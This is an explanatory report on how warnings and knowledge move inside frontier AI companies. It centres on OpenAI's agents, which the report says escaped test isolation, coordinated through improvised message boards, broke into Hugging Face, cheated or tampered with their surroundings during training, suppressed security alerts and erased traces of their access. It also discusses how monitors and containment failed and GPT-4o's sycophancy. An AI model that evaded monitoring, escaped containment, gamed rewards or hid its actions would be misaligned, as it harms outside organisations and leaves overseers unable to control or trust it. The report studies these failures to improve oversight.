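OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while French-Owen worked there. By the end, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, so most of the staff had had about a year or less to learn who knew what. He saw three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the company settled on one. He also saw about half a dozen internal code libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

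He attributed this duplication to a culture in which people start projects without asking permission and no central committee plans the code. Some duplication may be worthwhile, because three groups that build a coding agent separately are less likely to make the same mistakes, and the company can pick the best version. Having six libraries for one job is harder to justify, because an engineer who fixes a bug in one may not know that the other five exist.

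The remedies French-Owen describes depended on individuals. The best research managers noticed when separate projects were related and combined them in a bigger training run, but he says there were very few such managers. When the Codex team needed engineers who knew ChatGPT, it asked their managers and had two the next day. The team had about 17 people, including engineers, researchers, designers and a product manager, and built the product in seven weeks. He thinks a less experienced group would have failed.

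He also saw more safety work than the company's critics had led him to expect, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and said OpenAI should publish more of it. He worked on a product launch that he enjoyed, so his view of the research and safety groups was partial (he calls it a "little window"). OpenAI has put new restrictions on its research environment since he left.

Accounts from Anthropic focus more on writing down methods that work. In Fast Company's *Anthropic’s office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company*, Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, describes "Skills", packaged instructions for using Claude on a particular job. If someone in finance finds a good way to review contracts with Claude, they can save it as a Skill, and the next person can use it on their first day. This is a sensible way to spread a procedure, but the new user may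 never talk to the person who wrote it, so they may not learn why a step is there or when to ignore it.

Cat de Jong, Anthropic's head of applied AI, told the magazine that teams that rely heavily on Claude may work at a fundamentally different speed from other teams, and that this can create friction. She and Krieger were both speaking for a company that sells Claude, so her remark about friction is more informative than his praise for Skills, which he had more reason to offer.

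### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. It published the results in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In the table, "before" means August 2024 for the survey, which relied on staff's memory, and February 2025 for the transcripts.

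| Measure | Before | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving Claude (survey) | 28% | 59% |
| Productivity gain from Claude (survey) | 20% | 50% |
| Most actions in a row without human input (transcripts) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session (transcripts) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of Claude Code use for new features (transcripts) | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of Claude Code use for design or planning (transcripts) | 1.0% | 9.9% |

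Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. However, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work.

Many people said that Claude had broadened what they could do. One engineer who normally worked on back-end software built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. The transcripts support these stories. The security team devoted 48.9% of its use to understanding code, particularly its security implications, and non-technical employees devoted 51.5% of theirs to debugging. Alignment researchers used Claude to build visualisations of their data.

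People can do a job with Claude's help without being able to judge the result. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some staff worried about losing this kind of judgement. They used to learn how the whole system worked by reading a lot of code and documentation while hunting for a bug, but Claude now gave them the answer directly.

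Employees had also begun to ask Claude first about things they used to ask each other. One said he asked far more questions than before but sent 80–90% of them to Claude. Another depended on his team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior colleagues but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

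The survey's sample was not random. Anthropic got 68 of the 132 responses by posting in Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. More than two-thirds of the people it messaged didn't reply. It then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. Staff with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part.

Answers weren't anonymous, since the first item on Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. The questionnaire has no question about colleagues or mentoring, so the findings on those subjects come from the interviews, and "about half" means about half of 53 people. Most of the figures on use are rough, because staff chose from bands such as 20–40% and 40–60%. Someone whose use rose from 39% to 41% would have given the same answers as someone whose use rose from 21% to 59%.

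People can also misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic cites research by METR in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code, but a count of changes doesn't measure how useful they were. The transcripts show only how the mix of tasks shifted, not whether staff did more of any one task.

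Anthropic also had an interest in finding that its product works. This is a reason to doubt the productivity figures more than the complaints about lost mentoring, which don't help sell the product. Still, accounts from a few people who miss being asked for advice can't establish how much less often junior staff ask. Anthropic could have counted questions between colleagues on Slack before and after Claude arrived, but its report contains no such count.

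### What colleagues no longer hear

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that posts have declined in one of the main channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams also held office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance at these sessions fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

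This matches what Anthropic's staff said, but it comes from a different company and a different kind of evidence. It doesn't prove that AI caused the whole decline, because researchers would also ask for less help if the infrastructure broke less often. OpenAI treats the change as the removal of a bottleneck, which is reasonable, since a researcher whose experiment breaks at midnight would much rather get an answer right away than wait to meet with a colleague.

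An AI assistant can also help a diverse team use its knowledge. A virologist can ask it to explain a training curve repeatedly without worrying about looking foolish in front of well-known engineers, and then ask those engineers a better question. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed liked not having to take up a colleague's time. Newcomers and people from other fields may well gain the most, because they have the most basic questions and know the fewest colleagues.

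A colleague who answers a question also learns what the other person is working on, and perhaps that he is the third to be confused by the same dataset this week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes an employee who described work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors". Each favour created a little debt and a little awareness of the other person. The employee said Claude was faster and created no debt, but each request to it was a lost chance to work with someone.

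The same document describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and asked it to investigate. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. During that time, the engineer would probably have asked several colleagues for help, and they would have learned about the flag. With that many jobs crashing, nearly any company would give up those conversations for a quick repair.

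The trade is harder to accept when the problem is a doubt and nothing has crashed. Suppose five engineers independently notice the odd rise from 61% to 74%. If each has a 60% chance of mentioning it to colleagues, there is a 91% chance that at least two will, and someone may realise that the problem is widespread. If each usually asks an assistant instead and has only a 15% chance of mentioning it to a colleague, the chance that at least two do falls to 16%, and there is a 44% chance that no colleague hears about it.

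The second case may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's staff said they still asked each other the questions that needed judgement or context, and a question about an odd training curve might be one of these. The assistant might also find the cause. If the company allowed it to compare conversations, it could tell all five engineers that others had asked the same thing, although people might then be less frank with it. A simpler option is for engineers to ask the assistant in a channel that colleagues can read. Anthropic's questionnaire mentions an "#ask-claude" channel, which sounds like one.

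Code review may be changing in a similar way. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people spent the same total time on review as before, they would spend an eighth as much time on each line and know much less about their colleagues' changes.

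The evidence for these assistants' benefits is stronger than the evidence for their harms. Staff at Anthropic clearly did work outside their own fields, and the transcripts support their accounts. None of these sources links a missed hazard to a conversation that didn't happen, though such a case would be very hard to spot. A company could guard against losing such conversations with fairly little effort by keeping a weekly meeting where people from different groups show each other results they don't understand, even if an assistant has already offered an explanation.

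### Agents that message colleagues

Some AI agents now start conversations between colleagues. Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, told Fast Company that he had used Claude to build a draft-checking tool in one afternoon. An employee pastes in a text, and Claude flags possible legal problems by level of risk and posts a summary to the legal team's Slack. The lawyers still review everything. The agent seems to strengthen the link between the legal team and other employees, because the lawyers hear about each draft and can talk to its author.

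Requests for help are more delicate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many of the company's staff connect ChatGPT to Slack. He said people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would happily do if the coworker asked (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, but it fits the Anthropic employee's remark about favours. Someone who helps a colleague's agent may get no thanks and learn little about the colleague.

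According to Mint, OpenAI has also said that agents in its experimental training work sometimes message staff on Slack about bugs without being explicitly told to. Such a message could be very useful if, for example, it warned that the model being trained could open the file containing the answers. Mint doesn't report how often agents send these messages or how many are worth reading. If an agent sent fifty false alarms a day, staff would soon start ignoring the channel.

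The evidence is better for agents sharing research findings with other agents. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and passed their findings to agents working in parallel. In a combined 800 hours of work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week.

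Anthropic's summary doesn't compare these agents with others that worked alone, so it is unknown how much sharing helped. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also didn't have to carry a finding from one human team to another, which would mean working out who needed it and explaining it in terms they understood. The closest example at a frontier company may be Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos 5 to check its draft report on Opus 5 against internal Slack discussions, but staff had told the model what to look for.

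AI agents may also fail to pass on the most important messages. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent suppressed automatic security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

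## When warnings do not reach the people who decide

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work carried on or soon restarted. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the dates and is rare direct evidence of how a frontier AI company handled a series of warnings. But OpenAI was writing about itself, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week, so it had reasons to be careful about what it admitted.

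### From late May to 20 July

AI agents that were meant to take a cybersecurity test separately and offline found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to score well on the test.

An internal team noticed similar behaviour around 26 May. It saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether its members told anyone else.

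On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service that hosted the board. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know at the time that the message board existed, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents were back on the internet and had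 built a new message board.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about different activity, aimed at its own systems, and began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later.

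On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also found traces of OpenAI's systems. Each company had held part of the evidence, like members of a group with a hidden profile, and they made the connection within a day of comparing it.

### Passing on, recognising and acting

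A warning can fail because nobody passes it on, because the person who receives it doesn't recognise what it means, or because she understands it and carries on anyway. OpenAI's dates allow a rough sorting of what went wrong at each stage:

| Date | What staff knew | What happened next | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued | Unclear |
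| 27 June | Responders had traced an alert to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised against the need to stop | Recognising or acting |
| 5 July | Responders had found that an intruder controlled an internal service | They repaired it, and tests restarted two days later | Passing on |
| 13–19 July | Nobody is known to have noticed the break-in | Testing continued | Detection |

The best evidence of a failure to pass on knowledge comes from 5 July. Responders had known about the message board eight days earlier, but that information did not reach the company's incident response leaders when they needed it. A different group may have been on call that weekend, or the June alert may have been closed and forgotten. In either case, a short written handover listing unexplained findings might have been enough to inform the leaders.

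What went wrong on 27 June is harder to explain, because the staff on call had most of the relevant facts. They may not have recognised the danger. Models are supposed to hack things in ExploitGym, so signs of hacking could have looked like the test working as intended. If staff had grown used to agents misbehaving during these tests, this would resemble the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Or they may have understood the risk but not wanted to interrupt an important test, or thought the decision was somebody else's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That omission matters most here, because the explanation depends on what the staff were thinking.

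Accounts of late May differ in ways that affect who seems to be at fault. A subheading in The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* states that teams "failed to raise alarms". OpenAI wrote only that a team had observed the behaviour, so its members may have raised an alarm that someone else ignored. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" about the behaviour in late May. One team did, but a company can't act on what a team knows until someone with authority is told.

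OpenAI also judged its own response differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it conceded only that early signals "could" have led it to respond sooner. In the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admitted a mistake by saying that they "should" have, and acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs had contributed to the incident.

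### A warning that did reach executives

A month later, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

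Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, thinks the management should be replaced. The reporters described the warnings as ignored, but a reply that the schedule matters more suggests that someone read the warning and decided against it, which is in one respect worse than silence. The Times had seen the messages, so the story doesn't rest only on the memories of two unhappy employees.

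The emails are the best available evidence that authority, and not just communication, was a problem at OpenAI. The employees had pointed out a specific gap to people who could have closed it, and OpenAI later said the same gap had let the break-in go unnoticed. But the employees hadn't warned that agents were using a message board, and executives may have thought the tests were safely isolated. A fuller account would show what the executives believed about the tests when they replied.

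The emails and the July timeline show two separate problems. Executives had heard about the missing monitoring and continued anyway. The leaders who handled the July outage hadn't heard about the message board, so they couldn't have taken it into account, however cautious they were.

### Monitoring, containment and training

Most of OpenAI's account concerns technical causes. OpenAI says that it didn't monitor these tests closely enough, that its containment was too weak, and that training had rewarded some of the agents for cheating. These explanations could all be true, along with the failure to pass on warnings, because each concerns a different step. Training helps explain why the agents tried to cheat, weak containment explains how they got out, and inadequate monitoring explains why nobody stopped them in time.

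The case for monitoring is fairly strong. OpenAI already used systems that read models' written reasoning and flagged worrying behaviour on many of its training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also puts the main emphasis on monitoring, since the company was unaware of the breach for a week.

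But on 27 June, the monitoring worked. A tool raised an alert, people investigated it and correctly identified the cause, and the run continued. Another alert would have helped in July only if the people who received it had judged it differently. Better monitoring would have made the most difference from 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI had no alert it could have acted on before the break-in.

OpenAI describes weak containment partly as bad luck, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. This is a reasonable defence for the first escape but less convincing for July, when OpenAI repaired a service that agents had already taken over and gave them access to it again within two days. The responders fixed the flaws they had found, which is a sensible way to treat a broken service. If they had known that groups of agents were looking for a way out and sharing what they learned, they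 might have kept the tests offline until they could remove the service, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

OpenAI found that agents had received rewards during training after cheating or tampering with their surroundings, and that this behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had suspected earlier in August that training was the key to what went wrong.

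Impossible questions made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked this claim during its investigation, after the break-in. If its evaluators had taken the claim seriously beforehand, they could have removed the doubtful tasks or given the agents a way to report that a task was broken.

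Poor communication in May might also have made the training problem worse. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available. If the team that saw this behaviour in late May had told the people running the training, those people might have closed the loophole or thrown away the affected run. An alert in July could not have changed how the model was trained.

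Stopping the run on 27 June probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in by itself, since the agents responsible were working on later tests. It would have helped if OpenAI had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing. The company took the service offline on 5 July, but this delayed the agents by only a few days because the people in charge of the repair didn't have all the information. OpenAI could have dealt with missed warnings more easily than with any of the other explanations, because some of its staff already had the information.

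### Who must respond, and who may stop a run

OpenAI promised four changes to how it handles such warnings. It is writing escalation triggers, which are rules for when staff must pass a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Its examples include agents trying to get past a boundary and agents coordinating without permission, both of which staff had seen by 27 June. It will also name the teams that must join each response.

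The third change is to clarify decision rights, the rules about who may stop, restart or approve a piece of work. OpenAI lists decisions to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Under clear rules, a named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. However, the July leaders didn't know about the message board, and naming an approver wouldn't have changed that. Decision rights would help most if the approver also had to check for unresolved alerts from the previous few weeks.

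The fourth change is a time limit for the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A run could therefore continue for up to an hour even when everyone meets the targets, though that is much less than the five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

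Under this rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is mistaken, which reverses the burden of proof the Challenger engineers faced. The rule would also have given the on-call staff in June a reason to stop that didn't depend on their own judgement, which could matter a lot to a junior engineer worried about ruining an expensive test.

Suppose responders get 40 severe alerts a month, 39 of them false alarms, and can clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour. They will pause about four runs a month unnecessarily. The company might accept this, or it might gradually relabel doubtful alerts as less severe so that the rule no longer applies to them. The staff on call on 27 June thought the activity didn't justify stopping the run, and people with the same opinion could have given the alert a low rating. The rule therefore depends on someone writing down in advance what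 counts as severe.

OpenAI gives no evidence about the diversity of any of the teams involved. It doesn't say what the responders had studied, how long they had worked there, whether they knew the May team, or what their genders or nationalities were. Readers can't tell whether a different mix of people would have done better.

Its one claim about knowledge diversity is that recognising this kind of behaviour can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training. This is plausible, since a security engineer on 27 June might have seen a noisy test, while an alignment researcher might have been alarmed that agents working on separate tasks were cooperating at all. But OpenAI drew this lesson afterwards, and it hasn't shown that the June response lacked such a researcher or that one would have argued for stopping the run.

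### Signs that the changes are working

In September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet through a badly configured part of the network, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's new system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reported that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened its containment.

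OpenAI handled this much better than the summer's events. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May and the company had kept training for weeks, whereas a similar discovery in September led to a costly pause. But one successful response can't show how reliable the system is, and OpenAI chose to publicise this one. Staff might also have reacted quickly under the old rules, because by then everyone at the company knew about the Hugging Face incident. The model had also escaped again, so the containment still wasn't good enough.

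OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a check of this result. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, which would make the replay an easy test. The replay also doesn't show whether the person on call would have stopped the run after the alert.

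Two features of the new system could also help with other kinds of warnings. The most urgent alerts go to both the security and training teams, so neither has to remember to tell the other. The system also takes a random 5% of the activity that its initial filter marks as harmless and sends it to a model that reviews it more carefully. If an agent's misconduct were spread over 50 pieces of activity, each sampled independently, at least one would reach the reviewing model about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), even if the filter missed them all.

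Other evidence is less encouraging. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years there and described its safety culture as broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, which argues that OpenAI waits for problems to emerge before it fixes them. He cited a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A rule that staff must pause a run within 30 minutes is of little use if the run doesn't stop when they try to pause it. The October incident in which an agent suppressed security alerts is also worrying, because the rule applies only once someone receives the page.

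Robinson, who watched OpenAI's approach from the inside, also said that AI companies should bring in safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. He considered staying at OpenAI to argue for a change in its thinking but concluded that the company was moving too fast for this to work, so he evidently didn't expect new expertise to be enough without support from the people in charge.

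None of this evidence tests the part of the reforms that concerns people. The September alert came from a machine and went straight to a responder. A better test would be another case like the one in late May, in which an employee notices something odd that no monitor has flagged and has to reach someone who can stop the run.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a different kind of failure, because the people who decided to release it did know that expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI said in its public review that it had considered whether to hold back the update because of these subjective doubts, even though its evaluations and user tests looked good. It released the update, began to withdraw it three days later, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

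The decision-makers gave the user tests too much weight. People often like a model that flatters them, so a good score in such a test is weak evidence that the model isn't sycophantic.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem of this kind, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Their unease about an update raises the chance that it has a problem from 10% to about 31%. Now suppose users like 70% of the bad updates and 90% of the good ones. A favourable user test then lowers the chance only to about 26%. A decision-maker who trusted the user test over the testers because it seemed more scientific would have dismissed a one-in-four chance of a bad release.

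Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. This was a change in authority more than in communication, since the company already had this kind of evidence and was now promising to give it more weight. The episode also offers some support for varied teams, because the expert testers noticed something that none of the tests measured, though this didn't help users until the company changed its mind.

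OpenAI has acted on this kind of warning at least once. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a limited group of staff were trying out. They saw failures that the existing tests had missed. People had also noticed something in GPT-4o that the evaluations missed, but this time the company paused access. It built new tests, improved the training and added monitoring before it let some of the staff use the model again.

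OpenAI may have responded differently because it had learned from GPT-4o, or because the failures were more obvious. Taking a model away from a few employees is also much easier than delaying a product that the public is about to receive. If that was the reason, the pause is weak evidence of what the company would do with the same warning just before a launch.

### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

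In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

The evaluations could have been misconfigured in several ways. One engineer might have left a network connection open. Or, if an outside partner ran part of the test, Anthropic and the partner might each have assumed that the other had closed the connection. Only the second case would be a failure of coordination. The word "misconfigured" doesn't establish that such a misunderstanding contributed, so these breaches shouldn't count as evidence that communication matters most.

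The written instructions for the tests would probably settle the question. If they specified who had to isolate the models, and that person forgot, better communication wouldn't have helped much. If the two sides understood "isolated" differently, the fix would be to have the partner repeat the arrangement in its own words before the test began, as doctors do in the I-PASS handover.

Even without that detail, the comparison with OpenAI shows that its leadership or the habits of one response team can't be the only cause of the problem. Several companies had tests that reached real systems within a few months of each other. The models had become capable enough to exploit small mistakes that would have been harmless a year or two earlier, and staff at more than one company seem to have been slow to adjust.

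### Telling the people affected

Companies also have to pass warnings to outsiders. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found that its agents were connected to the break-in, and told the public the next day. It can therefore move quickly once it understands what has happened.

OpenAI was slower in other cases. In September 2026, it acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had just published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

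By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unusual activity by its agents. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that an alert doesn't necessarily mean anyone got in. The company acknowledged that its agents had accessed an Australian health statistics portal. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months.

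To judge whether OpenAI was slow to tell Australia, one needs to know when someone at OpenAI first realised what the agents had done, as well as the dates of the access and the notice. If staff found the records during the search and told the Australian government the next day, most of the delay came from poor monitoring. If a team had known for weeks, the delay came from a failure to pass the information on or a decision to withhold it. The length of the delay alone would not show the Australian government which of the three had happened. It would have lost the same time to check its systems in each case, but OpenAI would need a different remedy for each.

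The agents may have contributed to the delay. According to SGGP, a report by the security company Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had tried to remove traces of their activity after accessing government websites without permission. If so, OpenAI may have had to reconstruct the agents' access from other records.

The law doesn't always require companies to report such incidents. The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI says an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. With a model like that, it may be largely up to the company whether to warn outsiders. OpenAI's promised decision rights cover such notices "where appropriate", which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

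### What incident reports can prove

An incident report can show that particular people had a piece of information on a certain date and that the work continued. OpenAI's dates are specific enough to show that someone at the company noticed something before July. But a report written by the company usually can't show why people acted as they did, because the company chooses which of their words to publish.

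Outsiders examined part of the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the six days that METR and Redwood researchers spent at OpenAI. Its stated scope is 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Late May falls outside both periods. More importantly, the investigators studied the agents' reasoning, not the staff's, so readers can learn much more about why an agent joined the attack than about why an engineer let the test continue.

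METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search the training data and, ideally, to remove parts of it and see whether the behaviour changes. These methods could test OpenAI's claim that training encouraged the cheating. Testing its claims about escalation would require staff messages, records of who received each alert, and interviews with the people on call. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents then did.

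Investigators would also need to see the alerts that turned out to be harmless. Suppose cybersecurity tests set off 100 alerts a month and only one is serious. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right about 99 of them and would look careless only in the one case that became famous. If the staff on call on 27 June had seen dozens of similar alerts that month, their advice was a fairly ordinary mistake, and OpenAI would do better to make serious alerts easier to distinguish than to blame the people who missed one. If they had never seen agents use a message board, their decision to let the run continue is much harder to understand.

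Alabama's subpoena might eventually make some of these records public. If they show that the on-call staff asked to stop the June run and a manager refused, the problem was that the staff lacked the authority to stop it. If they show that nobody who responded in July had heard about the board because the June alert had been filed as routine, OpenAI mainly needs better handovers.

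## How widely safety knowledge should be shared

More people at OpenAI would have known about the agents' message board if handovers had been better, and this would have done no obvious harm. But frontier companies have good reason to keep some information from most of their staff, such as the design of an unreleased model. Compartmentalisation, or limiting information to the staff judged to need it, protects these secrets but can also hide a hazard from the one person who would have recognised it.

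### Why companies limit access

Every account that can open a file gives an attacker another way to steal it. Suppose 3,000 employees can read the design of a new model, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of them is about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 employees can read the design, the chance falls to about 5%. Attackers would concentrate on those 50 employees if they could identify them, so the real benefit of restricting access is smaller, but probably still large.

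AI agents strengthen this argument because they can act through an employee's account. In the summer of 2026, outside evaluators found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and use all of their users' permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A rogue agent could do much less damage through the account of someone with access to only one project.

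Designs are also easy to leak because the idea behind one may fit in a sentence, whereas a model's weights fill an enormous file. Mint describes recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. A rival who heard that this worked well could start experimenting the next day without seeing any code.

Some findings become more dangerous as they spread. A tester who discovers how to make a model give advice on weapons needs to tell the people who can fix the flaw and hardly anyone else. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, made a similar argument about research methods in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He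 also said the information was commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

### Hazards that staff can't see

People can't flag a hazard in work they aren't allowed to see. Suppose evaluators run a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags 40 suspicious cases a month. Another group then changes the design so that the model does more of its thinking without writing it down, and the flags drop to 15. Evaluators who don't know about the change may well report that the model has become more honest, when they would otherwise suspect that the monitor was missing things.

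Small chances add up across many people, which makes wide access useful as well as dangerous. If each of the 3,000 employees had a 0.1% chance of noticing a flaw in the design, there would be a 95% chance that somebody noticed it, compared with 5% if only 50 of them could look. But if the company picked 50 people who each had a 6% chance of noticing the flaw, they would do as well as all 3,000, provided that they didn't all make the same mistakes. Fifty model designers with similar training, for example, might never think about the monitor. A company can therefore keep a secret among a few people and still catch most hazards, as long as those few include some evaluators and alignment researchers.

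Public evidence about access limits inside frontier companies is patchy. French-Owen saw separate Slack workspaces with different permissions at OpenAI, and Transformer reported in 2025 that some company employees said they had little more access to models than academics did. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the best account of a closely held subject. It describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

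Employees can have more access than their company intends. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Journal that she had asked the company to remove her access to an executive's email, and that it still hadn't done so nearly a year later.

None of this shows that an access rule made a company miss a hazard. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage hadn't heard about the message board, but OpenAI hasn't said that any rule stopped their colleagues from telling them. Hazards missed because of access rules would be hard to find, since an employee who can't see a project doesn't know what she would have noticed in it.

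### What staff expect to be able to publish

Companies also review what their staff want to publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, remembered the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not the quality of the work. People also considered the review when choosing projects, because they didn't want to work for months on something they might never be able to publish.

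If he is right, the number of papers that reviewers block is a poor measure of the review's effect. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas and drop 30 because they expect a refusal, and reviewers block two of the remaining 70. The company could truthfully say that it refuses only 3% of papers, although its review has stopped 32 of the 100 projects. Colleagues lose out as well as the public. For example, a study of how often a model misleads its users would help the post-training group even if nobody outside the company read it.

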